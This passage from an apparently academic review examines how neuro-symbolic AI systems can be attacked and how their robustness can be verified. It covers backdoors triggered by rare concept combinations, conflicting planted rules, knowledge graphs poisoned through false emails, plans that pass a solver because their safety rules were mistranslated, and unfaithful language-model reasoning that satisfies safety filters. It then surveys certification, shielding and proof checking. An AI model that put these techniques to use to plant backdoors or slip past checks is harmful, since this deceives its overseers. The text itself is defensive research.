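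Such a crude edit would fail the first test with a red light and no pedestrian. A more careful attacker might add a backdoor, an exception triggered by only one rare combination of concepts. The driving task has about two million combinations, so ordinary tests would probably miss the exception. Write access to a plain network is also dangerous, because an attacker could replace its weights. Editing rules is easier than that, but the edit is also easier to find, because anyone who reads the rules can see it.

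An attacker can also do harm by adding rules. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints may degrade performance. In an extreme case, a new rule could conflict with the old ones. For example, one rule might require the car to stop for pedestrians, and an attacker might add another that forbids stopping on a certain road. If a pedestrian then stepped into that road, a layer that rejects any rule-breaking action would reject every action the car could take.

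Honest designers can also create conflicts like this, so a malicious conflict would be hard to recognise. Rombach and colleagues point out that a drug manufacturer must satisfy European manufacturing rules, ISO standards and the EU AI Act together, and they know of no existing way to combine such constraints.

Stored facts may be easier to corrupt than rules because more people and programs contribute to them. Rombach and colleagues propose a design for drug manufacturing that includes a "Case Graph", a database of past deviations, batches, suppliers and corrective actions, linked by relations such as "caused by". Neural networks extract these facts from investigation reports, emails with suppliers and other free text. Agents search the graph for precedents when they investigate a new case.

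Suppose a supplier wrongly claims in an email that a contamination happened during transport. If the network stores this claim as a cause, a later investigation of the same material may treat it as a precedent. The supplier has then corrupted the knowledge graph without breaking into any system. Checks on the graph can confirm that a cause is linked to a deviation and that both have the right type, but not that the claim is true. Agents also add to the graph, so an agent that relies on the false cause may store further errors.

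Rombach and colleagues say that regulated companies need to know which document each entry in the graph came from, whether it is still current, and which agents may change which parts of the graph. They describe these needs as largely unaddressed. Their argument is about record-keeping, not attacks, but the same records would help a company trace a planted fact.

In the DeepProbLog experiments, Corallo and colleagues excluded changes to the second number because, they say, changing it together with the image would reduce the attack to a trivial backdoor in the network. In the addition task, a trigger that makes the network output a 4 gives the sum 13 only when the other number is 9, which is about a tenth of the inputs. An attacker who could also set the other number to 9 would get 13 every time.

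The plain network in those experiments also received the second number, so tampering with that number would not be a new way to attack the system. It would be new if the program looked the number up in a knowledge base that a plain network would not use.

### Overloading the reasoner

An ordinary image classifier does about the same amount of computation on every image of a given size, but the amount a reasoner does can depend on the problem and, in the worst case, grow exponentially. Marra and colleagues discuss this as a computational burden in training and using neuro-symbolic systems. They do not show an attack, but an attacker who could choose the problem might be able to delay the answer or exhaust the system's memory.

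The danger depends on what the attacker controls. If the designer has compiled the rules into a fixed circuit, altering an image changes the probabilities that go into the circuit but not the number of additions and multiplications. To increase that number, the attacker needs a way to make the problem larger.

A system that reasons about relations between objects could face an intractable problem if an attacker adds false objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs. If the network estimates whether the objects in each pair are near each other, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations of answers. Adding two false objects raises the number of pairs to 66 and multiplies the combinations by about two million. A good reasoner doesn't check every combination, and many problems have a structure that makes them much easier. The theory shows that some problems are intractable, but not that someone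 could create one by placing objects beside a road.

A time limit prevents endless delay, but an attacker can exploit what the system does when time runs out. Marra and colleagues describe methods that calculate a lower and an upper bound on a probability and narrow the gap as they run. Suppose the car brakes if the probability of needing to stop is above 0.5, and the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7 when time runs out. These bounds don't determine whether to brake, so the designer must choose a default. If the default is to brake, an attacker can stop the car by making the calculation too hard to finish in time.

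An attacker could also make a language-model system repeat work. In Rombach and colleagues' design, an input that always led to invalid answers could make the system prompt the language model repeatedly, up to a limit on attempts. The system could then pass the case to a person, but an attacker who submitted many such inputs might overwhelm the reviewers.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

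Some systems must translate ordinary language into logic before they can reason. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, describes designs that translate a language model's plan into a formal specification. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together, then tries to prove that the plan is safe before the agent carries it out. The proof covers only the translated versions of the plan and the safety rules.

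A mistake in translation can reverse the result. Suppose a company's rule is that nobody may release a batch of medicine until the investigation into a deviation is closed. One plan closes the investigation and then releases the batch. The other releases the batch and then closes the investigation. Here is how a solver would judge them under three versions of the rule:

| Formal version of the rule | Close, then release | Release, then close |
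|---|---|---|
| No release comes before the closure (correct) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Any plan with a release also has a closure | Accepts | Accepts |
| A closure comes after every release | Rejects | Accepts |

All three versions are logically consistent, and the solver makes no error in any row. The second version is probably the most dangerous because it accepts every correct plan, so nobody would notice the mistake in normal use. An attacker who found it could get the bad plan approved with a valid proof.

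Translating a whole set of regulations creates many opportunities for error. If, for illustration, each of 50 clauses had a 98% chance of being translated correctly and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 50 right would be about 36%. Rombach and colleagues say that language models can interpret regulations with reasonable accuracy, but that writing a formal constraint with a precise meaning is a different task. They cite ShieldAgent, which uses language models to turn safety policies into probabilistic rules, as a sign that automated translation is feasible, but they consider a reliable method for regulated processes an open problem.

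They suggest that language models could draft the formal rules and that symbolic methods could check them for consistency, completeness and faithfulness to the regulation's intended meaning. Consistency is the easiest of these to check by machine. Someone has to supply examples with known correct answers to check faithfulness. The two plans in the table are enough to expose both mistakes if someone who understands the rule has decided which plan should pass.

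A company can translate its rules once and review them carefully, but the system must translate each new plan while it is running. If the language model leaves out a step, perhaps because of misleading text in a document it read, the solver may prove that a plan is safe when the agent follows a different one. The designer can reduce this risk by having the agent execute the formal plan that the solver checked. The agent then can't carry out a step missing from the proof, although each step must still mean the same thing in the formal plan as in the real system.

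### What an attacker can learn from the rules

Readable rules help attackers as well as auditors. Attackers can use reachability to pick a target. In the clothing task, they could correctly identify bags and trousers as the two best targets from even a rough estimate of reachability.

An attacker can also learn from the rules which concepts to change. Corallo and colleagues publish the rules for their driving task, which combine the network's concepts into reasons to go and reasons to stop. The car drives forward if there are only reasons to go, and stops if there are only reasons to stop. If there are both, the situation counts as invalid and neither action can be derived. DeepProbLog then chooses the most probable of the remaining answers.

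Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 that there is a reason to stop, such as a red light, and 0.05 that there is a reason to go. An attacker then raises the second figure to 0.99 without hiding the red light. If the two are independent, the calculation is as follows:

| What the network reports | Result | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a reason to go | Forward | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 |
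| Only a reason to stop | Stop | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Both | Invalid | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 |
| Neither | No action | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

The car drives forward, even though the network still gives a 90% probability that it should stop. Under these rules, "forward" beats "stop" whenever the reason to go is more probable than the reason to stop. An attacker who had read the rules would know to create a convincing reason to go instead of tampering with the red light. With the simpler rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", this attack would have no effect.

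Corallo and colleagues did not test this attack, and it might be difficult to alter an image so that it produces such probabilities. As a defence, a monitoring program could detect that 89% of the probability falls on a combination that is invalid under the rules, and stop the car.

### Valid derivations from false concepts

When an attacker corrupts a concept, the derivation that follows is still valid, just as it is with a reasoning shortcut. In an example from Corallo and colleagues, the network classifies a 5 as a 7, and the trace contains the correct calculation 7 + 8 = 15, so someone who sees only the trace has no reason to doubt it.

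Sometimes the attacker can choose the false explanation. An attacker who wants the self-driving car to stop can make it report a pedestrian, a red light or both. Investigators could check a reported red light against the traffic signal's records, but they couldn't check whether a pedestrian had been there and walked away, so the attacker might prefer that explanation. The trace would then lead investigators away from the attack.

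Scaraggi and colleagues argue that greater interpretability can increase people's trust in AI systems. This is a benefit only if the explanation deserves that trust. If a plain network stopped for no visible reason, the investigator would at least know that the cause was still unexplained, and might keep looking.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes how a language model's unfaithful reasoning can also satisfy safety filters by serving as a persuasive justification. A symbolic checker that examined only this reasoning could approve a harmful action because its justification obeyed the rules, so the checker needs to examine the action itself.

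Designers can make false traces easier to detect by storing the original input with each trace. If they keep only the symbols, to save space or protect privacy, nobody can later compare the symbol "red light" with the image it came from.

### Measuring the connection between the parts

Tests of the separate parts can miss these failures, since the network may recognise most images correctly and the rules may be sound. Agiollo and Omicini, in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, argued in 2023 that researchers need measures of trustworthiness designed for the interaction between the two. They took the seven requirements in the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and restated each for neuro-symbolic systems:

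| EU requirement | What to assess in a neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | How far the interaction of the two parts improves informed oversight |
| Robustness and safety | How the interaction affects the system's stability |
| Privacy and data governance | The quality and accessibility of both data and symbolic knowledge |
| Transparency | The gain over the neural part alone |
| Fairness | Bias that arises from the interaction |
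| Environmental and social well-being | The resources the combination saves or wastes |
| Accountability | How much better the system can answer for its decisions than the neural part alone |

On robustness, Agiollo and Omicini point out that symbolic knowledge can stabilise a network, but a network can also produce imperfect symbolic knowledge, as it might when it fills a database from emails. They describe symbolic methods as "in principle trustworthy by design", but do not assume that these methods remain trustworthy when combined with a network.

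They also explain that requirements are not enough, because a requirement such as "fairness" sets no level that a system must reach. It therefore can't be used to judge which of two systems is better or whether either is good enough. They call for measures adapted to particular kinds of system, and concentrate on systems that add symbolic knowledge to a network and systems that extract readable rules from one. They propose what to measure, but do not establish how any system would perform under attack. Corallo and colleagues say that Parmar's threat model does not establish this either.

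Reachability, from the later backdoor study that Agiollo co-authored, comes close to such a measure. Researchers should report it alongside how often the attack changes the concept, because a network can be badly damaged even when the target's reachability is low, as happened in the addition task with the target 0.

Systems that extract rules need a different test, because the rules might match a backdoored network on every clean image and contain nothing about the trigger. The rules would appear accurate, and an auditor who relied on them would miss the backdoor.

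### Inspecting, signing and repairing

Defenders of neuro-symbolic systems can reply that the added parts are also easier to protect, because people can read explicit rules, sign the approved version and correct mistakes without training a new network. Rombach and colleagues note that drug manufacturers already maintain, version and audit their regulations, procedures and process models, and that the person who investigates a deviation may not approve the resulting corrective action. A company could likewise require that different people write and approve each change to its rules.

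Inspection can reveal weaknesses before an attacker uses them. In the published driving rules, a right turn requires that nothing blocks the way, while the rule for a left turn has no such condition. The difference may be harmless, because "reason to go left", which the listing does not define, might already exclude obstacles. An auditor can notice the difference in a minute and ask about it, whereas nobody could find a similar gap by reading a network's weights.

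A digital signature lets a system detect any change made after approval. Developers can sign rules or a network's weights, but rules have the advantage that the person signing can understand what they are approving. A signature doesn't correct a bad rule or protect against an attack that happened before approval, so signing a network that already has a backdoor leaves the backdoor in place.

Signed records have a similar limit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls for a cryptographic link between each action of an AI agent and the reasoning, stored memories and observations that led to it. Such a link can prove which text the language model wrote before it acted, but not that the text describes the real cause of the action. The link would still be valuable after an attack. If a company discovered that a stored fact was false, it could delete the fact and also find and review every action that had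 used it.

How easily someone can repair the damage depends on which part the attacker changed:

| Part | Can a person inspect it? | What does a repair require? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Yes, if there are few enough | Editing the rule and testing how it interacts with the others |
| Stored facts | Individually, but rarely all of them | Removing the false fact and anything derived from it |
| Translations | Yes, by comparing them with the original text | Correcting the translation and running the solver again |
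| Concept network | Mostly by testing its outputs | Retraining, usually with corrected data |

Scaraggi and colleagues expect systems that hold part of their knowledge in symbols to need less retraining. For instance, a designer could prevent the red-light attack by changing the driving rules so that any reason to stop overrides a reason to go. With the probabilities in the example, the car would then stop with probability 0.9, whatever the attacker did to the other concept. This change would not protect against an attacker who could make the network overlook the red light.

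## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

A rule that any reason to stop overrides a reason to go protects the car only if the network detects the red light. A guarantee about how the car behaves on a real road also has to cover how the network detects the light from the image.

To turn "robust by design" into a statement that someone can prove, a designer has to specify which changes to the input it covers and which property of the output must survive them. The proof then has to go through both the network and the reasoner. For an image x, a limit ε on the change to each pixel, and a yes-or-no answer y that the system gives when its probability is above 0.5, the statement could be

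for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε: P(y | x′) > 0.5.

An attacker can refute the claim that a classifier is robust on an image by finding one changed version that it misclassifies. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because the attacker tries only some of the possible changes. The share of images that survive known attacks is therefore an upper limit on the share for which the classifier is robust, and the share for which a proof exists is a lower limit.

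### Carrying bounds from the pixels to the answer

Systems like DeepProbLog compile their rules into a circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) attach this circuit to the network's outputs. The whole system then becomes a single calculation that existing neural network verifiers can process.

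The tool replaces each pixel value with an interval, from ε below the value to ε above it, and does all the arithmetic on intervals. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output then lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The tool repeats this through every layer of the network and then through the circuit.

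Take the car that stops for a pedestrian or a red light, and suppose that no change within the limit can move "red light" outside the range 0.7 to 0.95 or "pedestrian" outside 0.02 to 0.2. If r and p are the two probabilities, one compiled form of the rule is

P(stop) = r + (1 − r) × p.

If one concept stays fixed, the result changes in a straight line as the other varies, so the extremes must lie at the ends of the two ranges. There are four combinations to check:

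| Red light | Pedestrian | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.706 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.760 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.951 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.960 |

The probability of stopping stays above 0.7, so the car stops for every image within the limit. The number of combinations to check doubles with each concept, but interval arithmetic avoids checking them. It gives a lower bound of 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.701 and an upper bound of 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.01. The upper bound is impossible for a probability, and arises because the calculation uses 0.95 for r in one place and 0.7 in another. But the true range always lies inside the calculated one, so the lower bound still proves that the car stops.

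If the range for "red light" started at 0.4 instead, the lower bound would fall below 0.5 and the proof would fail. This would not show that a successful attack exists, because the network's own bounds may be too loose, or there may be no single image that produces both of the lowest values.

### Sums and dashcam images

Manginas and colleagues first tested the method on sums of handwritten digits. They trained the digit reader with digit labels, and it was 98% accurate. The table gives the share of sums that they could prove robust when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. One method used intervals throughout, and the other used an exact solver for the rules:

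| Number of digits | Intervals throughout | Exact solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

The intervals lose little accuracy and save a lot of time. With a limit of 0.01, the exact solver verified no sums of five or six digits in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, the exact tool that Paul and colleagues used for their explanations, took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit reader alone.

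The addition rule seems to have given no protection. If each digit had to resist the changes separately, 90.6% for two digits would imply 86.2%, 82.1% and 78.1% for three, four and five, and the exact results are almost the same. This is to be expected, because no combination of digits can contradict the rule.

The second test used 3,143 frames from dashcam videos. One network detected red lights and stopped cars ahead, and another chose between braking and accelerating. Both were more than 96% accurate. The rule required braking for a red light or a stopped car. A frame counted as robust if the probability that the rule holds stayed above 0.5.

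| Largest change per pixel | Frames proved robust | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% | 0.09 seconds |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% | 0.09 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% | 0.09 seconds |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% | 0.09 seconds |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0.09 seconds |

The method is fast enough for real images, but the changes in this table are tiny. Richards and colleagues let their attacker change each pixel by 0.03. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004. Every limit in this table is below that, so an attacker could not alter even one pixel. The intervals become looser as they pass through the layers, so the low figures do not show that the networks fail under larger changes. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would allow proofs for much larger changes.

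The property matters as much as the limit. In this test, the probability that the rule holds is

b + a × (1 − r) × (1 − c),

where b and a are the probabilities of braking and accelerating, r is the probability of a red light, and c that of a stopped car ahead. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a red light, so that r and c are both 0.02, and also makes the other network accelerate with a probability of 0.95. The result is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. The system satisfies the rule almost perfectly while the car runs a red light. The proof covers consistency between the two networks, which is less than safe driving.

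Such a proof also takes the trained network as given. Corallo and colleagues contrast verification against small input changes with the attacker they study, who corrupts the training data. A network with a backdoor could pass verification on clean images, because the trigger patch changes a few pixels by far more than the verified limit.

### Certificates from several predictors

Earlier researchers tried to get larger guarantees by giving the reasoner redundant evidence. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) divides the proof into two parts. The first bounds how far an attack can move the output of each "sensor", a neural network that detects one thing. The second bounds how far those movements can shift the reasoner's answer.

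For the first part they used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and averages the network's outputs. Changing the image slightly has little effect on the average, because most of the noisy copies could have come from either version. Let g be the average output and σ the strength of the noise, and let C limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average for the altered image then lies between

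Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a sensor reports a cat with an average probability of 0.9 and C equals σ, an attack can lower this to 0.61 at most. If C is twice σ, it can lower it to 0.24.

The reasoner was a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight and makes combinations that break heavily weighted rules less probable. The main test had 25 sensors, for 18 kinds of primate and seven larger groups such as "ape" and "monkey". The rules stated which kinds belong to which group and which groups exclude each other. With σ at 0.25, these shares of predictions were provably both correct and stable:

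| Limit on total change | Sensors under attack | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The rules help most when few sensors are under attack, because they can then use the other sensors to correct the errors. But all 25 sensors take the same picture as input, so an attacker who alters the picture reaches all of them. The assumption that an attack reaches at most half the sensors is more reasonable if they have separate inputs, such as a camera and a LiDAR. Yang and colleagues point out that the rules also can't distinguish close relatives such as a gorilla and a chimpanzee if an attacker completely fools the gorilla sensor.

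A provably stable prediction can still be wrong. In the first row, 95.0% of the predictions with rules were provably stable, but only 85.0% were both provably stable and correct, so about one in ten was provably stable but wrong. Without rules, the two figures were equal.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, removed the limit on the number of sensors by smoothing the whole pipeline at once. The certificate then covers any change to the image within the limit, whichever sensors it affects. Since smoothing treats the pipeline as a single classifier, the reasoner doesn't have to be exact. The researchers replaced exact reasoning with a neural network that approximates it, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules. The table compares the share of answers that were provably correct and stable with the best earlier method:

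| Task | Limit on the change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with listed attributes | Total change of 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words from a known list | Total change of 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Traffic signs | Total change of 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

These are the strongest certified results for symbolic knowledge among these studies, and they support the weaker form of the robustness claim. The gains depend heavily on the task, ranging from one percentage point to almost 49. Zhang and colleagues also report that combining more networks without rules doesn't achieve similar results.

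A successor returned to exact reasoning. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, used probabilistic circuits, which calculate the effect of weighted rules exactly in a single pass. Suppose an attack makes the main classifier report a stop sign with a probability of 0.9, while the shape detector correctly gives "octagon" a probability of 0. If the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" has weight w, the corrected probability is

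0.9 / (0.1 × eʷ + 0.9).

With w = 1.5, the value in the experiments, this is about 0.67. The rule weakens the false answer but does not overturn it.

COLEP's guarantee is based on conformal prediction, in which a system lists several labels and the right one is on the list at least, say, 90% of the time. Attacks can break this guarantee. Kang and colleagues calculate how far an attack could move each corrected probability and use the worst case to decide which labels to list, which preserves the 90%. The list may be longer as a result, and a list of every possible sign would satisfy the guarantee without helping the driver. On traffic signs, animals and CIFAR-10, their certified coverage was higher than that of an earlier method without rules. Their attacks also targeted the complete pipeline, which is a stricter test than attacking the main classifier alone.

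Their proof that the pipeline outperforms a single classifier requires useful detectors and useful rules. The octagon rule, for example, would help little if most other signs were octagons too. Chen and Zhao's proof for their redesigned classifier assumes that the attributes are independent given the image and that the network predicting them is randomised in a way that limits its sensitivity to changes. Under these assumptions, the bound for the ordinary version grows with the number of attribute combinations, and the bound for the redesigned version does not. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual difference under attack may be smaller.

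### Rules that apply while the system runs

A penalty in training gives none of these guarantees, because it encourages a network to follow a rule without enforcing it. A constraint that the running system enforces holds however much an attacker changes the input. If its rules forbid "forward and stop", DeepProbLog will not output that combination for any image, even if the attacker redraws the picture completely or has planted a backdoor. But this guarantee doesn't cover whether the predicted concepts are right.

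Shielding applies the same idea to actions. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two arrangements. In one, a neural network proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it violates a safety specification. The shield can also signal the replacement to the network, which can then learn from it. In the other, the shield first gives the network a list of safe actions to choose from. Marra and colleagues add that a shield can work during training, when a robot that learns by trial and error might otherwise damage something.

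Suppose a shield forbids a car to accelerate at a red light. The car approaches a red light in low sun, and the detector gives "red light" a probability of only 0.08. The driving network proposes to accelerate, and the shield allows it because the detected state contains no red light. The car drives through the junction, even though the shield worked as specified. A shield that listed the safe actions in advance would have made the same mistake, because it would have used the same detector.

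The designer could make the shield more cautious by forbidding acceleration unless the probability of a red light is below 0.01. This would have stopped the car, but it would also stop it at many green lights. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) distinguishes safety requirements, such as never entering an unsafe state, from performance requirements, such as reaching a goal in a given time. A shield that never lets the car move meets the safety requirements but not the performance requirements.

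Rare errors also add up, even with a perfect shield. If the detector misses one red light in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the car has about a 63% chance of running at least one of the next 1,000. Marra and colleagues say that uncertain perception may call for probabilistic guarantees, and that reasoning over longer periods can require much more computation.

Verifying the network can supply part of what the shield lacks. If a proof shows that "red light" stays above the shield's threshold for every change to an image within ε, the shield will block acceleration for all the changed images too. This combined guarantee holds only where the detector was right about the original image. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods can partly test the neural and symbolic parts separately, but that some combined designs need adapted or entirely new methods.

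### Proofs that a machine can check

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee because it doesn't depend on the neural network, so it needs no limit ε on the size of a perturbation. When a language model writes a proof in Lean, the checker examines every step, regardless of where the proof came from. An attacker who took over the language model could stop it from finding proofs, but could not get a false statement accepted as long as the checker is sound and the statement stays the same.

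The certainty applies only to the formalised statement, which may differ from what the person who formalised it meant. This is a modest problem in mathematics, where the statement is often short and its terms have exact definitions. The problem is serious for a car that must detect pedestrians, because nobody has an exact definition of which arrangements of pixels show one.

Some researchers apply proof checking to the reasoner itself. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) presents a compiler for OWL, a language for describing categories and relations, with proofs in Lean. One proof shows that the compiled circuit calculates the probability that the rules define. A user can therefore rule out a mismatch between the circuit and its rules, but the network that supplies the circuit's input probabilities may still be wrong.

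*CPUNeSy* (2026) extends the guarantee to stored facts. The system records the source that supports each fact, every conclusion follows from the stored facts and rules, and deleting a source removes the stored conclusions that depend on it. In the earlier drug-manufacturing example, deleting a supplier's false email would also delete what the system had inferred from it. The theorem assumes that the program that checks facts against their sources is sound. Even then, the check can establish only that the email makes the claim, not that the claim is true.

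A language model can also draft the formal description of a system. In *Event-B Agent* (2026), a model checker and a theorem prover test each draft, and faulty drafts are repaired in a loop. People who build such loops need to control who may edit the requirement, because weakening it is often the easiest way to make a proof succeed.

### The cost of exact answers

Exact guarantees can take too long to compute. Weighted model counting, which DeepProbLog uses to calculate its answers, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Counting them all is generally harder than finding one. Compiling the rules into a circuit moves most of this work to a single step before the system runs, but the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the problem and may not fit in memory.

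Without a compiled circuit, exact verification may have to search through every combination of lowest and highest concept probabilities and solve a counting problem for each. Manginas and colleagues show that this is NP^#P-hard, where NP^#P is a class that combines search and counting. With a compiled circuit, the search is still NP-hard for each image. Yang and colleagues similarly proved that checking whether the reasoner in their pipeline is robust is at least as hard as calculating its answer.

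Faster hardware helps, but it doesn't change how the computation scales. Designers can also train a neural network to imitate the reasoner, as CARE does, but the network may break the rules, so they need another source of guarantees, such as smoothing.

Anytime methods, which gradually narrow the bounds on a probability, are a better compromise for many decisions. Marra and colleagues describe one, ApproxDPNL, which fixes concepts one at a time and can stop early with certified bounds. In the dashcam example, the search might start with "red light", which has a probability of 0.9. A red light means the car must stop whatever the other concepts are, so the probability of stopping is at least 0.9. The search can end there, even if the rules mention 20 other concepts. An approximation that keeps only the most probable proofs, like Scallop's, may produce the same number, but it gives no upper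 bound on the probability, so we can't tell how much it has left out.

The saving depends on the image. When the probability is close to 0.5, or many concepts each have a small effect, the search may have to examine most of the combinations to determine the decision.

When full certification is out of reach, Marra and colleagues suggest certifying single components or giving guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. Component guarantees are easy to combine, but the combined guarantee weakens quickly as components are added. If each of 21 concepts is wrong on at most 1% of images, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 21%, because the errors may occur on different images. A conditional guarantee for a self-driving car might cover only dry roads in daylight. The car then has to detect when it has left those conditions, and the component that detects fog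 or dusk is likely to be another neural network.
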